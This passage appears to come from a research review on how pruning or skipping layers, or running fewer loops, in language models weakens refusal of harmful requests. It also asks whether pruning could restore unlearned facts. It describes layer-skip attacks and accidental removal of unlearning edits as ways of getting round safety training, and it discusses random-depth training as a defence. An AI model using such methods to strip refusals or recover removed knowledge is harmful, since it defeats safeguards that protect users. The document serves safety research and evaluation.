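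A related method, described in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), changes what it prunes when it detects an adversarial prompt, to protect the parts of the model that matter most for refusal. The paper reports refusal rates up to 50 per cent higher than with ordinary dynamic pruning for the same amount of computation. The method prunes structures smaller than whole layers, so the result shows only that choosing what to prune with safety in mind can help.

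### Why results after pruning disagree

Permanently pruning whole layers has produced results that seem to contradict each other. Li and Harris used Men and colleagues' ShortGPT method to remove 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 32 layers. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 73.2 per cent.

Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. When they ran Qwen3-1.7B at half its depth, its rate of harmful help fell slightly, from 8.9 to 6.2 per cent.

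Neither shortened model was usable. The Llama model solved 2 per cent of GSM8K problems and the Qwen model under 1 per cent. The Llama model also refused 77 per cent of harmless requests, and the Qwen model refused 98 per cent. The Qwen model rarely helped with harmful requests, but this isn't a sign of safety because it refused nearly everything.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers scored broken text. On WildJailbreak, 98 per cent of the pruned Llama model's answers got stuck in a loop. Azizi and colleagues warn that an automatic judge can mistake on-topic rambling for harmful help, so they discard repetitive answers before scoring. Without such a filter, a high rate of unsafe answers may partly reflect how badly the model writes. The two groups also pruned different models in different ways, which could produce a real difference in safety.

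Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, pruned 12.5 to 25 per cent of the layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused 66 to 97 per cent of unsafe requests before pruning and only 29 to 51 per cent afterwards. Their GSM8K scores fell much further, to at most 7 per cent of the original. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusal phrases but didn't check whether the other answers were harmful, so much of what replaced the refusals may be useless text.

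Refusal is therefore not always the first ability a model loses. When whole layers are removed without repair, arithmetic often collapses too, and anyone who tests it will notice. Losing refusal is more worrying when the model otherwise still works well.

Azizi and colleagues found clear examples in recurrent-depth models, which run the same layers several times in a loop. Running fewer loops saves computation without removing any weights, so it differs slightly from skipping a layer. With two loops instead of four, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking solved 69.2 per cent of GSM8K problems, down from 77.5. Its rate of harmful help rose from 3.8 to 20.5 per cent, and over 99 per cent of its answers to harmful prompts passed the filter for broken text. As in FlexiDepth, the model could still detect harmful requests, since a classifier distinguished them almost as well after one loop as after four.

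A capability score measured after skipping therefore doesn't show that the model still refuses harmful requests. Even a safety score can mislead if it combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. In tests by Dhoka and colleagues, the intact Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97 per cent of unsafe requests and 51 per cent of harmless ones. After pruning and one form of healing that used no safety examples, it refused 50 per cent and 6 per cent respectively. Averaging correct behaviour on the two sets gives 73 per cent for the original and 72 per cent for the healed model, which hides the drop in refusals of unsafe requests. Testers need to report both rates, measured with the same layers running as in the version people will use.

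### Training refusals to survive at any depth

Safety training can prepare a model for reduced depth. Azizi and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during safety training, much as LayerDrop varies the layers. When run with one loop, the model trained this way refused harmful requests at a rate 40 percentage points higher than harmless ones, compared with 12 points after standard safety training. In Huginn-0125, a recurrent model with a different design, random-depth training kept the rate of harmful help at or below 4 per cent at every depth from 1 to 32 loops, compared with a peak of 19 per cent after standard training. It did not reduce accuracy at full depth.

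Skipping random layers during safety training might likewise protect an ordinary model against a layer-skip attack, by teaching it to refuse without relying on any one layer. But the experiments changed only the number of loops, and the researchers assumed that a company was trying to save money, not that an attacker was choosing the most damaging layers to skip.

### Could pruning bring back forgotten facts?

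Nobody seems to have tested whether unlearned facts return when someone prunes a model for speed. If the pruning happens to remove every edited layer, it has the same effect as a deliberate layer-skip attack.

An engineer who pruned an unlearned model could easily delete the edit without knowing it was there. Dhoka and colleagues used a standard pruning rule that removed layers 13 to 16 and 24 to 26, counting from 0, from the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Qwen2.5-7B, which also has 28 layers, LUNAR's edit worked best at layer 16. Ordinary capability tests wouldn't reveal that the edit was gone, because they don't cover the facts the model was supposed to forget.
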